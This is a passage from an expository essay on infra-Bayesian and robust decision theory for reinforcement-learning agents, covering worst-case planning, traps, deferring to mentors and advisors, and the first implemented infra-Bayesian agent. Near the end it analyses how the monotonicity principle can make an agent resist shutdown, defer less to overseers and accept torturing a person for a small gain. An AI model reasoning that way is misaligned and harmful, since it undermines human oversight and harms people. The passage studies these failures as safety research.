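Rectangularity can make an agent too pessimistic, as it did with the three-colour urn. But if Murphy's choices stay linked, solving for each state separately can give the wrong answer, because the law that is worst at one state may conflict with the law that is worst at another. Grand-Clément shows that the Bellman equation with randomized actions is correct for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular after all mixtures are added.

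Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be infeasible. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved results of this kind, and Grand-Clément presents a short proof adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. Suppose n towns are joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, has no choices to make, and earns 1 for every step spent there. Murphy sets the probability of taking each road, aiming to keep the traveller away from home. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1. Those on the roads into each town must also add up to 1, and this constraint links all the towns.

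Under this constraint, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Discounting makes irregular returns better for the traveller than regular ones with the same average, so Murphy does best when every return takes exactly n steps. This requires a round trip that visits every town exactly once, so Murphy can push the traveller's total down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) if and only if such a tour exists. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a map has such a tour, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. If Murphy could set the roads out of each town independently, its problem would be an ordinary MDP.

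Some linked sets are still manageable, such as those in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). There, the distribution for every state and action is a fixed-weight mixture of a few shared distributions, and Murphy chooses the shared distributions. The optimal policy is then again an ordinary optimal policy for the law Murphy chooses, and that law is the worst one for the policy.

Murphy's choices can also be linked over time. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, one of two levers leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the agent returns to the levers after each visit. Murphy chooses the good lever at the start and cannot change it later. With γ = 0.9, an agent without memory does best by tossing a coin each time, which guarantees an expected discounted reward of about 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see which room it reaches, and pull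 the good lever from then on, which guarantees about 4.29.

If Murphy can switch the levers before every visit, the first result gives no information about the next, and both agents are back at 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that this holds more generally. When Murphy sees the current state and can choose again at each step, the agent gains nothing by remembering the past, and any set of laws gives the same guarantee as its smallest rectangular extension. An agent that plans for a single robust MDP of this kind therefore has nothing to learn from experience.

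### A safe action and a risky action

The smallest interesting case has two actions that the agent can choose between again and again. The safe action pays 0.5. The risky action pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and otherwise pays nothing. With γ = 0.9, the robust Bellman equation is

v = max(0.5 + 0.9v, 0.4 + 0.9v).

The solution is v = 5, and the agent plays safe. Starting from zero, robust value iteration gives 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on, converging to 5. An agent that used the midpoint of the interval, 0.65, would take the risk and expect a total of 6.5. Its total would average 4 if the probability were always 0.4, and 9 if it were always 0.9.

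A minimax-regret agent would also take the risk, as it did with the unknown urn. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret for MDPs with uncertain rewards because they find that maximin produces conservative policies. They also point out that maximin has the practical advantage of breaking down into one problem per step, as in the Bellman equation. Breaking down minimax regret in this way would give the adversary too much power, because it could change the rewards at every step.

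We can instead split the interval into two hypotheses. The risky action wins with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5 under the first, and between 0.7 and 0.9 under the second. If the first is true, the safe action is at least as good whatever Murphy does. If the second is true, the risky action is better by at least 0.2 per round. The right action now depends on which hypothesis is true, which the agent can learn only from experience.

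A simple learner could play the risky action 230 times and continue only if it won at least 60% of those rounds. By a standard bound on random fluctuations, this rule has at most about a 1% chance of picking the wrong action, even if Murphy varies the chance of winning from round to round within the true interval. Over 10,000 rounds without discounting, the learner's maximin regret is at most about 33 points if the first hypothesis is true, with 23 from the trial and the rest from the chance of a wrong conclusion. If the second hypothesis is true, its regret is at most about 20 points. The agent that treats 0.4 to 0.9 as a single set never tries the risky action, so its regret under the second hypothesis is 2,000 points.

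The split also assumes that one of the narrow hypotheses is true. Neither is true if the chance of winning is really 0.6, or if Murphy can move it anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. A careful designer would therefore keep the wide interval as a third hypothesis. The learner must then keep watching the results after the trial, because Murphy could let it win often at first and rarely later. It can protect itself by returning to the safe action for good once its total falls a fixed amount below what it would have earned at 0.5 per round. Its regret on the wide interval then stays below roughly that amount, however long it plays.

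### One hypothesis and one game

A robust MDP is a single imprecise hypothesis. For each policy, the hypothesis contains every distribution over histories that Murphy can produce by choosing from K(s, a) at each step, where each choice can depend on the whole history so far. In the example, the interval from 0.4 to 0.9 defines one robust MDP, and each of the two narrower intervals defines another.

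As Appel and Kosoy explain, a robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game in which the agent picks the action and Murphy picks the distribution of the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Satia and Lave noted the similarity when they proposed robust MDPs. According to Grand-Clément, full rectangularity corresponds most closely to games in which the players take turns, so Murphy sees the agent's action before choosing. With s-rectangularity, both players move at the same time, and the agent may need to randomize.

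*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs the game explicitly for s-rectangular sets. Murphy's moves are the extreme points of the set, and it can reach any other member by choosing randomly among them. For the risky action, Murphy needs only the moves 0.4 and 0.9, and can reach 0.65, for example, by tossing a coin between them. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) treats s-rectangular robust MDPs as a generalization of zero-sum stochastic games. They are more general partly because a set with a curved boundary has infinitely many extreme points, while a player in a finite game has finitely many moves. The equivalence is useful in practice because a method for solving one problem often solves the other.

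Within a single robust MDP, the infra-Bayesian update rule is unnecessary because its uncertainty set is rectangular. The rule becomes useful when the agent assigns prior weights to several robust MDPs, since a weighted mixture of rectangular sets is generally not rectangular.

Suppose the agent gives the two narrow hypotheses equal weight and will play two rounds. In the first round, the risky action guarantees an average of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, so it already beats the safe action. The agent plays it, planning to play safe in the second round if it loses, which would earn 0.5 out of a possible total of 2. It wins. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the multiplier for each hypothesis is

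0.75 × (its lowest chance of a win) + 0.25 × (its highest chance of a win).

The 0.25 is the share of the possible total that the plan would have earned after a loss. The multipliers are 0.425 for the first hypothesis and 0.75 for the second, which raises the second's weight from 0.5 to about 0.64. A Bayesian who replaced each interval with its midpoint would reach almost the same weight. If the plan had earned more or less after a loss, the infra-Bayesian agent would have used a different point in each interval.

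### Training in a simulator and learning in the world

Robust reinforcement learning usually starts with a simulator. The designer estimates a distribution for each state and action, then takes K(s, a) to be a ball, the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the estimate. The interval from 0.4 to 0.9 is a ball of radius 0.25 around a simulator in which the risky action wins 65% of the time. Training in the simulator teaches the agent the centre more accurately but never shrinks the radius, so the agent still acts cautiously in the real world.

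Appel and Kosoy drop the assumptions that the sets are balls and that the agent trains at their centres. They object that the usual approach requires a simulator accurate enough for the real world to lie inside the ball, and that the agent's hypotheses must include an exact description of the simulator. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe fairly well how a household robot moves and how the objects it handles behave. People's behaviour requires sets of distributions, and people may react to the robot's earlier actions in ways that are hard to predict, so the robot has to learn about them by working among them. Appel and Kosoy cite one exception to the usual approach, a work where the agent learns from the actual robust MDP, but there each state and action has either a single distribution or a set that the agent already knows.

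The recent work on "online" robust reinforcement learning sounds closer to infra-Bayesianism than it is. In *ORVIT* (2025), the agent acts for K episodes in the nominal environment, which is the centre of the ball. The aim is to minimize

the sum over episodes of (the best robust value) − (the robust value of the policy that the agent used),

where a policy's robust value is what it would earn under the worst law in the ball. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same set-up and the same measure for problems too large for a table of states. It emphasizes that the agent cannot explore freely, since it has to control the risk of bad worst cases while it learns. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) also measures regret by robust values. One of its bounds grows as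 √K and includes a factor of e^(H/β), where H is the length of an episode and β is a parameter of the robust value. "Off-dynamics" refers to a difference between the transition law in training and the law in use.

Robust regret of this kind and maximin regret both compare the agent with the best guarantee in the set, but the agent's data come from a simulator in the first case and from the real environment in the second. The earlier learner plays the risky action and returns to the safe one if its losses mount. In the real environment, it has low maximin regret on the interval from 0.4 to 0.9, because it can observe whatever Murphy does and respond. In the simulator, the risky action wins 65% of the time, so the learner almost certainly never returns to the safe one. Its robust regret then grows by 0.1 per episode, because the risky action's robust value is 0.4 and the safe action's is 0.5.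 The agent can't learn from the simulator how much worse the real environment could be, so the designer has to specify this through the radius.

An agent that learns in the real environment doesn't need to know the radius, because its class of hypotheses can contain balls of many sizes around the same centre. If a small ball is true, so is every larger one, and a learner with low maximin regret on all of them earns nearly as much as if it had known the smallest true radius. But it makes its mistakes in the real world. In the example, it may lose 23 points over the 230 trial rounds, whereas it would have lost none in a simulator. If a robot can break something valuable during its trials, training in a simulator with a generous radius may well be the better choice.

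### Constraints on whole histories

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also express constraints that do not split into a separate constraint on each step. Suppose a machine earns a point in each of ten rounds unless it fails, and it can fail at most once. A set of distributions over whole histories can encode this limit directly, which guarantees nine points. A robust MDP with a single state has to allow a failure in every round, so it guarantees none. Adding a second state, "has already failed", restores the guarantee of nine. Adding states this way is often possible, but it enlarges the state space. It also requires the agent to observe what the extra state records, because a policy in a robust MDP depends on the current state.

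The levers show a subtler difference. Suppose Murphy must choose one transition law and keep to it, and the modeller makes the set of laws convex. Murphy can then choose a law under which each lever leads to the reward half the time. The agent learns nothing from its first attempt, and its guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is also convex, but it mixes distributions over whole histories. In the even mixture of "the left lever is always good" and "the right lever is always good", Murphy tosses a coin once and keeps to the result. The agent can still learn from its first attempt, so its guarantee stays at 4.29.

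Another difference, according to Aryal and colleagues, is that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can depend on the agent's policy. Robust MDPs usually describe an environment that does not depend on the policy, with uncertainty only about its transition probabilities or rewards. Omega's coin game does not fit that description, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses cover it. In Aryal and colleagues' implementation, the designer can also nest weighted ("classical") mixtures and unweighted ("Knightian") unions of hypotheses in any order.

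### Where the two literatures solve the same problem

The two theories recommend the same policy when an agent knows the true robust MDP and only has to plan. An infra-Bayesian learner must solve the same planning problem whenever it considers a hypothesis of this form, and robust value iteration solves it efficiently when rectangularity holds. Both literatures also study how to learn to play unknown zero-sum games over repeated episodes. Because of the equivalence with stochastic games, Appel and Kosoy could treat the setting of earlier work on that problem as a special case of their own and compare their episodic regret bound directly with the earlier one.

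The methods could be combined for learning as well. Grand-Clément discusses optimistic MDPs, in which the agent may assume the most favourable law in a set. If the set is rectangular, this is an ordinary MDP whose agent picks the law along with the action. A learner that is optimistic between hypotheses and pessimistic within them needs both steps. If it can choose a credal set for each state and action independently from a list of candidates, the same reasoning gives

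v(s) = max over a, max over K in the list for (s, a), min over P in K of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

In the safe-or-risky example, the list for the risky action contains the two narrow intervals. The more favourable one guarantees 0.7, so the learner tries the risky action first. If the results do not fit that interval, the learner removes it from the list, and the solution to the equation is then the safe action. Evidence from a long episode is harder to use, because it may rule out certain combinations of sets without ruling out any one of them. When that happens, the remaining hypotheses are linked across states, and the equation no longer applies.

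## Which dangers the maximin rule guards against

A cautious agent may refuse to count on gains it cannot predict, avoid harm it could never undo, or defer to someone else when it is unsure. The maximin rule directly provides only the first of these, and only for what a hypothesis leaves open. An agent can have one of these habits without the others. An investor who always assumes low returns may still sign a contract they can never leave, and a surgeon who checks every irreversible step twice may never consult a colleague.

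### The stroke and the meteor

One reader of the 2020 introduction doubted that anyone should plan for the worst case. The reader argued that in the worst case a person could die of a stroke within seconds, but nobody chooses plans by how well they do in that event. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. Its prior includes many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. She said the theory assumes the worst only about what the agent doesn't know and cannot learn.

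An example shows how the update rule can produce such learning. Suppose a stroke on any day reduces the agent's total utility to 0, and the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One limits the chance of a stroke to 50% a day, and the other limits it to 1%. After ten days without a stroke, the rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the lowest probability of surviving that long under that hypothesis, which is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 for the 50% limit and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 for the 1% limit. The hypothesis with the 1% limit now has 99.9% of the weight. A hypothesis with no limit would lose all its weight after one day without a stroke, as the urn hypothesis did when only a black ball could pay.

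The reply works only if some hypothesis in the agent's class limits the risk. The same reader pointed out that an agent with an incomplete list of hypotheses does not know the real worst case. Kosoy counters that planning for an average case assumes more, because it requires the whole world to be simple and not just some of its properties.

In another exchange, a questioner wanted an agent playing a bandit game to ignore the possibility that a meteor might crash through the ceiling and kill it. Another participant answered that something similar happens anyway if the meteor is in a separate hypothesis under which the agent dies whatever it does, since such a hypothesis does not affect the agent's choice. The same is true of a "meteor of bliss" that makes everything wonderful forever.

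The questioner then noted that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if a meteor is coming. Much depends on where the agent puts the meteor, as the following numbers show.

| Action | Ordinary game (weight 0.95) | Meteor possible (weight 0.05) | Weighted value | Worst case in a single credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Say goodbye to everyone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
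| Phone parents, then play | 0.599 | 0.05 | 0.572 | 0.05 |

If the meteor and the ordinary game are separate hypotheses, the agent makes a quick phone call and then plays. It would prefer a day of goodbyes to playing only if the meteor hypothesis had a weight above 0.75. If the two share a credal set, Murphy can always choose the meteor, so the agent spends its time on goodbyes. The reply in the discussion made the same distinction between full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, which leads to the goodbyes, and a small weight on a hypothesis that allows it, which justifies only minor precautions.

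### Why no learner can handle every trap

The second kind of caution concerns traps. A trap is a state that, once entered, makes the agent's regret grow in proportion to time, whatever it does afterwards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it gets 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles.

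Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it takes action a with probability p, its expected loss over N rounds is at least (1 − p)N in the first environment and at least pN in the second. These lower bounds add up to N, so in at least one environment the agent expects to lose at least half of what it could have earned. More experience cannot help, because the first action settles the outcome. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent risks a large loss whether or not it tries the action.

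Imprecise hypotheses do not remove the difficulty. If the agent treats the two environments as separate hypotheses, each has a value of N, and the argument applies unchanged. If the agent merges them into one credal set, neither action guarantees anything, but choosing by a private coin toss guarantees N/2 on average. The benchmark therefore falls to N/2, and an agent that tosses the coin has no maximin regret on the merged hypothesis, even though it ends up in the trap half the time.

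The maximin rule also gives no special weight to permanent losses. Suppose a third action yields 0.4 per round and never leads to the trap. With the merged credal set, the agent still prefers the coin toss, because an average of 0.5 is more than 0.4. It would choose the third action if that yielded 0.6. A utility function that penalized the trap more heavily would make the agent more careful, but it would do the same for a Bayesian.

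Kosoy has said that infra-Bayesianism deals with nonrealizability and is, to a first approximation, orthogonal to dealing with traps. She considers something like the absence of traps sufficient for an infra-Bayesian agent to learn. This condition holds, for example, for a finite set of hypotheses under which time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one episode to the next. IUCB's optimism between hypotheses is harmless there, but not in the example above.

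Plaut and colleagues sort the existing approaches to traps into three groups. Most work assumes that the agent can make up for any mistake. One version compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as successful, since all its remaining actions are equally good. A smaller body of work gives the agent enough knowledge to avoid disaster from the start, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. The third group lets the agent ask for help.

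### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines worst-case choice with outside help. Kosoy made her remark about traps when comparing infra-Bayesianism with work of this kind.

Their agent has a prior over a countable class of complete world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these models.

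Suppose waiting has an expected reward of 0.5 under every model. Going has an expected reward of 0.8 under a model with weight 0.6, 0.7 under a model with weight 0.3, and 0 under a model with weight 0.1. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the two most probable models, so it goes. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and waits. An infra-Bayesian agent that treated them as separate hypotheses would value going at

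0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.69,

and would go. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the weights only determine which models to consider. A model that barely makes the list can still veto a plan.

A pessimistic agent explores little, so it needs another way to discover better policies. At any step it can defer to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their current weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, an agent whose worst-case value is 0.5 defers with probability 0.2 when the mentor it draws would get 0.9. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

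Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Their main safety result, the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, concerns an event E that has never happened. It applies if the computation needed to recognize E is within limits that the class of world-models sets. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor is acting, is at least

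1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of a certain false model. In this model, the world behaves exactly as it really does until E happens, and every reward after that is 0.

The proof works because no evidence can distinguish this false model from the true one before E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the false model always remains on the agent's list, and any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a higher value, and if there is none, it defers.

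The theorem covers disasters that nobody knows how to describe, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. The agent is also reluctant to cause good unprecedented events, because the argument doesn't depend on E being bad. And the mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E.

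All these results assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter suggest using a class large enough to make the assumption harmless, such as all semicomputable world-models, but that makes the calculations intractable. The reply to Kosoy was that the two theories have very different results about similar objects, and Kosoy agreed that there might be some way to merge the theories. An infra-Bayesian agent could get similar protection if all its hypotheses left open what follows E, since Murphy would then make E disastrous under each of them.

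### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's work on traps predates infra-Bayesianism and uses ordinary hypotheses. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act directly or delegate to an advisor and see what the advisor does. Each hypothesis consists of an MDP and a policy for the advisor. There are finitely many hypotheses, one of which is true, and each has finitely many states and actions.

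The advisor must be "sane" under every hypothesis. A sane advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. The algorithm divides time into intervals and works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and adopt a policy that is optimal under it.
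2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
3. Update the weights after each round, using the advisor's choice as evidence as well as the new state, and discard any hypothesis whose weight becomes too small.

A sane advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so an action is safe if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. In the example with actions a and b, the advisor always takes a under one hypothesis and always takes b under the other. Neither action meets the condition, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice reveals which environment the agent is in, and the agent never needs to delegate again.

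The agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per round, so it plans over roughly T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proves that the agent's total regret is at most of order T^(3/4) and that the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). For T = 100 million, ignoring the other factors, the agent delegates about 100 times and loses about 1% of the possible reward. But the other factors can be large, and both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5.

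The agent can do much better than its advisor. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor who acts at random is sane, provided ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would earn an average reward, but the algorithm still learns to act almost optimally. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs less from its mentor, who does not have to be safe or ever act optimally, but its performance guarantee is weaker.

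*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help must, in general, either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe. A later paper by Plaut and Liévano-Karim extends this result to agents that must also earn reward, and to infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same situation twice. It assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns from one state to similar ones.

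In that paper, both the number of queries and the regret relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The regret bound grows as the number of rounds raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the dimension of the state space. The exponent is 0.75 in one dimension but about 0.95 in ten, so the agent may need a very long time to approach the mentor's performance.

The maximin rule alone gives an agent no general reason to ask an advisor. Asking is another action, and its value depends on what the hypotheses guarantee about the advisor. Suppose the agent with the merged credal set can let an advisor take the first action. If the set allows only advisors who avoid the trap, asking guarantees the full reward and the coin toss guarantees only half, so the agent asks. If the set leaves the advisor's behaviour open, Murphy can make the advisor walk into the trap, so asking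 guarantees no reward and the agent tosses the coin. An agent that can't rule out any behaviour by its overseers is therefore less likely to defer to them.

### The monotonicity principle

Worst-case reasoning can even make an agent indifferent to harm that it causes. The problem first appeared in an extension of the theory, which Kosoy and Appel present in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Agents in this extension regard themselves as part of the physical universe, and their losses depend on which computations the universe runs. A person's experience counts as one of these computations.

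In this theory, a hypothesis can establish that the universe runs a computation but can never rule one out, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal it. Suppose an agent loses 10 only if a certain computation runs. Whatever the agent does, that computation could be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 10. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent the computation and will start it for any small benefit. It behaves as if running more computations could never make things worse, so Kosoy and Appel require loss functions for which this is true.

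They acknowledge that the principle has odd consequences. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and additional copies of itself can never be bad. They note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down, which would make it a poor candidate for caution that involves deferring to others. They suggest that perhaps only perfect physicalists must obey the principle, and humans are not perfect physicalists. The formalism may also be wrong. An agent might rank death above the worst outcome because it can never rule out an afterlife. Another option is to accept the consequences.

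David Matolcsi, a critic of parts of Kosoy's research programme, argues that the problem is not confined to physicalism. He states the monotonicity principle as follows: "the agent acts as if no event had negative value." In his example, a child will get an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent accepts, for these reasons:

1. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about anything on which it has no information.
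2. It has no information about most of the universe, such as the inside of quarks. In the worst case, these places already contain an enormous number of copies of this person, all suffering the same torture.
3. The badness of torturing n perfect copies in the same way grows more slowly than n, so one more copy adds almost nothing.
4. Ice creams are good, so in the worst case the unobserved places contain none, and the child's ice cream counts in full.

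For example, suppose n identical tortures have a badness of 1,000 × √n, and an ice cream is worth 1. If Murphy can hide up to a trillion copies, one more torture adds only about 0.0005 to the badness, so the agent tortures the person for the ice cream. If badness grew in proportion to n, the extra torture would add 1,000, and the agent would refuse however many copies Murphy had hidden.

Matolcsi defends the third premise by considering a simulation of a person in pain. Running it on two computers doesn't seem twice as bad as running it on one, and a computer that checks every step by repeating it has in effect run the simulation twice. One commenter did not think that copies matter less. Matolcsi accepts that rejecting the premise would block the argument, but infra-Bayesian physicalism would then need reworking, since it assumes that an identical second experience makes no difference. He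 also points out that a very large universe raises puzzles for other theories, but without Murphy, an agent has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams.

Kosoy's reply concerns the second premise. She says the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but does not know whether they are necessary. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses limited the number of hidden copies would not have to obey the principle. This reply seems right, and it makes the argument an objection to a particular choice of hypotheses more than to the maximin rule. But the limit has to be strict, because in the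 example even a million hidden copies would reduce the loss from another torture from 1,000 to 0.5.

Another commenter worried that an agent that assumes the worst would do all kinds of horrible things, because they would still be better than what it expected. Matolcsi thought this went too far, because the agent can see that the chair in its room is not broken. It soon learns that something prevents Murphy from breaking chairs, and it has no reason to break the chair. His own objection applies only to what the agent cannot observe.

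A third commenter questioned whether pessimism is always realistic. Random changes usually make things worse, because most of our surroundings are already well organized, but in a minefield they may make things better. A student who scores below 20% on a five-choice test would do better by guessing. The commenter proposed a Murphy who pushes every situation, up or down, towards the utility of a random state. An agent that assumed this Murphy would be quicker to sabotage a system designed to cause suffering. It would also lose the guarantee that motivates the maximin rule, because things can turn out worse than random.

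*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing how the agent infers computations from physics. The original method allowed any computation to be running, but the revised one starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the physics permits. The agent can then assume that a harmful computation is not running unless the agent's physical theory gives a reason for it to run. This default is optimistic about harmful computations, so it limits the pessimism that caused the problem. Kosoy thinks the principle still reflects a limit on learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that it is not.

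## What the first implemented agents did

In a workshop paper of May 2026, Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as bandit problems. The paper's title claims that such agents outperform classical reinforcement learning in worst-case robustness. After checking that the code reproduces Bayesian behaviour where it should, the researchers test this claim on two bandit problems and a game against a predictor.

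### How the agent stores its beliefs

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but a program needs only a few of them. It can drop any a-measure that never determines a lower expectation, and any that is a mixture of others. The remaining a-measures are the corners of the set, called its "extremal minimal points". For example, with two arms whose chances of paying each lie in their own interval, the program needs only four corners, and the agent updates only those.

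The designer builds beliefs from single a-measures using classical (weighted) and Knightian (unweighted) mixtures. A classical mixture of a set with m corners and a set with n corners can have up to m × n corners, because it pairs every corner of one set with every corner of the other. A Knightian mixture has at most m + n. Nested classical mixtures can therefore require a lot of computation.

The agent also needs a compact record of the past. If an arm pays either 1 or 0 and its rounds are independent, it is enough to count the pulls N and the wins R. A probability measure is then a list of possible winning chances pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and it gives a particular sequence of results the probability

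Σ cᵢ × pᵢ^R × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−R).

For example, suppose an arm's winning chance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. After two wins in three pulls, the weight on 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of winning the next round is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This ordinary Bayesian learning takes place inside each a-measure.

The agent uses the maximin rule to choose from a finite list of policies, some of which are randomized, and then draws an action from the chosen policy. It passes both the policy and the action to the environment because some test environments respond to the policy itself.

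The first experiment compared the infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. Both had the same hypotheses and random seeds, and the infra-Bayesian agent had a single a-measure, so Murphy had only one option. Their regret curves were identical. This is evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't test whether worst-case reasoning helps.

### Two arms with unknown odds

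In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and the agent does not know how. The worst-case average reward is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2.

Aryal and colleagues gave their classical Bayesian agents priors that put all the weight on one corner of the permitted region. Three of the four corners also favour arm 2. Only the corner where arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4 leads a Bayesian agent to choose arm 1. If the true probabilities are instead 0.3 and 0.8, an agent with that prior loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per round, which happens when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

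The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent, because that prior gives arm 1 an average of 0.5 and arm 2 an average of 0.6. The test therefore shows only that a Bayesian can do worse with an unfortunate prior, not that Bayesian agents do worse in general. The paper's argument is that a Bayesian cannot determine which prior to use from the intervals alone.

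Always pulling arm 2 does not minimize worst-case regret, which is the measure used in the experiment. An agent that pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8 and arm 2 with probability 5/8 has an expected regret of at most 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 per round if arm 2 is better, and at most 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.1875 if arm 1 is better. The maximin rule excludes this mixture because the rule maximizes guaranteed reward rather than minimizing regret, and the mixture guarantees an average reward of only 0.3625.

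The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. But the standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already handle this danger by moving towards arm 1 while it gives more reward and moving back if it stops. Their √N regret bound means that in the long run they would average close to 0.4 or better in every permitted environment, and close to 0.7 if arm 1 always gave a reward with that probability. Such an algorithm would have been a harder baseline to beat than a Bayesian agent certain of the wrong corner.

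### Newcomb's problem

The next test involves an environment that responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that contains a small sum and an opaque box that may contain a large sum. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

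Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends two-boxing because the agent can no longer change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because that choice is evidence that the opaque box is full.

In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and has accuracy α, from 0.5 for a random guess to 1 for perfect prediction. An agent that always one-boxes finds a full box with probability α, so it earns

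10α

on average. One that always two-boxes finds a full box with probability 1 − α, and earns

11 × (1 − α) + 1 × α = 11 − 10α.

One-boxing and two-boxing earn the same on average when 20α = 11, or α = 0.55. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its average is 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11). This is linear in p, so randomizing never beats the better pure policy. The implemented agent correctly one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it. At α = 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2.

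The maximin rule contributes nothing to this result. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so Murphy has nothing to choose and the agent has nothing to learn. A Bayesian agent that used the same formula to compare whole policies would have made the same choices. The authors report that their approach is also optimal in two other games from the literature on prediction, Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game, some versions of which require randomization.

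Many classical learners estimate the value of individual actions, and these value-based agents can fail where the implemented agent succeeds. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove that any policy that a value-based agent converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the agent normally cannot converge to one.

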